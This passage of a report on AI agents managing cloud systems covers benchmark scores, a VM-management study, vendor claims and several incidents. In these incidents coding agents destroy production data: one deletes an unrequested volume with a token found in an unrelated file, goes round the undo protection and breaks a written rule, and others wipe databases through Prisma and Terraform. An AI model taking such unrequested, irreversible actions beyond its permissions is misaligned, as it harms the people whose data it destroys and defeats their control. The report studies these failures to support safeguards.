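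The agents' repairs succeeded 68 to 89 per cent of the time when they had found the cause of the problem, and 22 to 62 per cent of the time when they had not.

### Hardware faults and overloads

Thirteen of the problems contain kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. On these, Claude Code both correctly diagnosed and repaired the failure in 28.2 per cent of runs, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 in 17.9 per cent and Codex in 15.4 per cent. On problems taken from earlier benchmarks, the three agents did so in 57.8 to 63.7 per cent of runs.

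These figures come from only 39 runs per agent, so the exact scores are unreliable. Claude Code's score on the new failures, for example, rose to 48.7 per cent when the researchers added noise, but the noise is unlikely to have helped it. The gap between old and new problems is still large enough to take seriously.

In one of the new problems, a server's disk returns occasional read errors. Claude Code and STRATUS blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk's health reports. An agent that made this mistake on a live host might restart the application there and leave its data on a failing disk, when it should move the work elsewhere.

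Another problem simulates a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its cause has ended. A hotel-booking application gives up on each internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. When a processor briefly slows down under heavy traffic, thousands of requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded. The agents could find the faulty retry settings or the shortage of capacity, but none found both.

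Live migration could plausibly set off the same failure. In the earlier example, the final transfer alone paused the VM for 80 milliseconds, which is longer than this application's time limit. An agent moving such a VM would see a successful migration followed by a seemingly unrelated overload. Before moving a busy VM, the agent should therefore compare the expected pause with the time limits of the services that call the VM.

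### Managing VMs through four interfaces

The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan is smaller but closer to the daily work of managing VMs. Four agents performed the same jobs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each through a different interface. The table gives the success rate for each kind of job, with the average number of steps in brackets:

| Interface | Creating VMs | Changing VMs | Reading their state |
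|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Python library | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Terraform | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Web portal | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

No interface was best at everything. The web agent read a VM's state well because the portal displays it clearly, but creating several machines took so many clicks that the agent got lost. The Terraform agent did badly on changes, partly because the record of existing resources was too long for its model to read at once. It was still the best at the switch from "standard" to "spot" described earlier. The other agents had to replace the VM step by step and failed when they tried to save an image of the old one.

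That failure is fairly safe if the agent stops there. An agent that ignored the error would delete a VM it had not saved, so a gateway should refuse the deletion until the image exists.

The study covered only 11 jobs, and its agents used models from the GPT-4 generation. Newer models can read much longer records, so the Terraform scores in particular are probably out of date. The study also counted only completed jobs and steps and did not measure what failed attempts left behind, which matters more for a VM that people are using.

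### Reports from companies that run agents

Several companies have published results from agents that help to run their own systems. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, maps 1,794 studies of cloud and edge computing, including 88 on agents for cloud operations. Four of the agents stand out because their developers report use in production:

| Agent | Use in production | Reported result |
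|---|---|---|
| KRCA | Six months | Found the faulty service with an accuracy of 0.88 and cut diagnosis time by 77.3% |
| XiHe | More than 3,000 incidents in 12 months | 94.6% accuracy; cut the time to find a cause by 25.8% |
| OncallX | Length not given | Responded in 21 seconds and sorted incidents in 4 |
| DualLane | More than a year | 96.5% accuracy in offline tests; 7.1% agent-induced errors |

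Most of these results, like Google's figures for its own tools, measure how well an agent helps people investigate an incident, not how safely it acts without approval.

DualLane's 7.1 per cent is the most interesting figure because it is the only one that measures errors caused by the agent. But the mapping study doesn't define such an error or state what the percentage is a share of. Errors in 7.1 per cent of all operations would be alarming for power commands, but 7.1 per cent of the failures that engineers investigated could be quite good.

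Balasubramanian cautions that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, that none has been independently replicated, and that the reports share no common benchmark. Operators also have more reason to publish successes than failed trials. The mapping study is itself somewhat uncertain, because a single author classified the work from abstracts with the help of a language model.

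An experiment in the same collection had less favourable results. On a test installation of a mobile phone network, access to tools raised the average success rate of agents' repairs from 10.9 to 61.1 per cent over 900 experiments, but almost four in ten repairs still failed with them.

### PocketOS: one deletion and several accounts

Incidents on live systems can reveal a kind of failure that no benchmark included. The best documented incident in this report happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms and hosted its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Both companies published accounts, and they agree on what ran.

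Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway's API a single "volumeDelete" request. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

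PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered no tokens restricted to particular operations. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that tokens restricted to a single project or environment were available, but concedes that the website did not make the choice clear. Both statements can be true, since a token restricted to the test environment would have protected the production volume but could presumably still have deleted test volumes.

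The API had no preview, confirmation step or undo. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but the agent bypassed this protection by using an older route to the same operation. PocketOS's setup also included a written rule against destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rule failed, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

### Did PocketOS get its data back?

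Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion. At that point, the deletion seemed to have removed the volume's backups too, and Railway could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. Its customers had no booking records for people arriving to collect cars, so the company was reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

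Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab says PocketOS was running again with all of it. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery.

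Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months closely follows Crane's first post, so it probably describes the situation before the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. That period starts when the two men made contact, so it doesn't conflict with an outage of more than a day.

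PocketOS probably recovered most or all of its data after a damaging weekend. Neither company published an independent check or the time of the last recovered booking, so a small loss remains possible. If customers entered new bookings into the three-month-old copy in the meantime, someone would also have had to merge them with the recovered data.

The backups survived, but PocketOS could not see or restore them for more than a day. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its API, and it also delays deleting the volume's backups.

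### What the agent wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the volume was shared.

This statement, which newspapers quoted as a confession, calls for more caution than other reasoning traces because the model wrote it after the event in answer to a question. The guess it describes is plausible and fits the known facts, but a language model asked why it broke the rules will usually produce a fitting explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the command.

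The API request is much stronger evidence because it identifies the operation and the volume, and both companies published it. Railway reports that the request was authenticated, so its software treated it like any other valid command. This record shows what happened but not why the agent did it.

### A comparison that emptied the database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, describes another deletion on 28 July 2026. According to the summary on its *Prisma* page, a developer reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5 had reset a live database while repairing a personal project.

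The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch database that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent supplied the address of the production database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

This case is hard to handle with any policy that allows previews and forbids changes. A comparison command sounds like a preview, and it would have been one with the right address, so a gateway that checked only the command's name would have let it through. To stop it, the gateway would have had to check the address and identify it as production. A simpler protection is to give the agent's comparison tools a credential that can't delete production tables, but here the developer had granted the agent production access.

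The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Some of it had to be rebuilt, which suggests that no complete, recent backup was available. The database entry relies on the developer's report, so the evidence is weaker than in the PocketOS case, where two parties with opposing interests agree on the command.

### A server migration with Terraform

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that during a server migration at DataTalks.Club, a website run by Alexey Grigorev, Claude Code ran Terraform commands that deleted the site's production systems, including its database and backups. The report attributes the loss to too much reliance on the agent and too few safeguards, such as manual review and tests of the backups.

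Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, so the deletion could have been previewed. If someone read such a list beforehand, it did not prevent the mistake.

The OECD summary is AI-generated, so details found only there may be unreliable. It reports the loss of 2.5 years of data, but the PocketOS case shows that an early report of lost backups doesn't prove the data is permanently lost.

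### What the incidents have in common

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | DataTalks.Club, reported March 2026 | Personal project, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ran | One API request to delete a volume | Destructive Terraform commands | A database comparison pointed at production |
| Preview or confirmation | None in the API; the website had a 48-hour undo | Terraform offers a preview; the report blames a lack of manual review | The command was itself a comparison |
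| Backups | Seemed lost; the provider later recovered the data | Reportedly deleted with the live systems | Unclear; the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content |
| Evidence | The exact request, from both companies | A summary of the founder's account | The developer's own report |

In all three cases, the agent had access to production and issued a valid command. As far as the reports show, no attacker was involved. The agents were trying to repair or move something, and deletion was either a step in their plan or an unforeseen side effect.

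All three were coding agents working for small organizations or individuals. None moved VMs between hosts or controlled a server's power, and none seems to have worked behind an execution gateway. The cases are therefore evidence of what can happen without the safeguards discussed here, but not of how well those safeguards work.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

Publicized incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because they don't show how many operations were harmful or how many comparable operations there were in all. Three deletions would be a terrible record over 100 attempts but an excellent one over three million, and nobody has published the total number of attempts.

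The count of failures is also unreliable. A company that restores its data within an hour may tell nobody, and some agents may cause damage that no one notices or traces to them. Reports probably favour dramatic deletions, which a founder may describe to millions of readers, over slow harm, such as a cluster losing its spare capacity unnoticed.

Larger collections of reports also don't show how often agents cause harm, because people file reports mostly when something goes wrong. Balasubramanian describes a study that searched 16,586 issue reports about coding agents and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of them of high or critical severity. Those failures make up 3.3 per cent of the reports, not of the tasks that agents attempted.

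Such collections are more useful for showing when failures happen. In that study, over 65 per cent occurred while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up software. The PocketOS and July cases fit this pattern, since both agents were trying to repair something. But agents may spend most of their time on such work, in which case it would account for most failures even if it were no riskier than other tasks.
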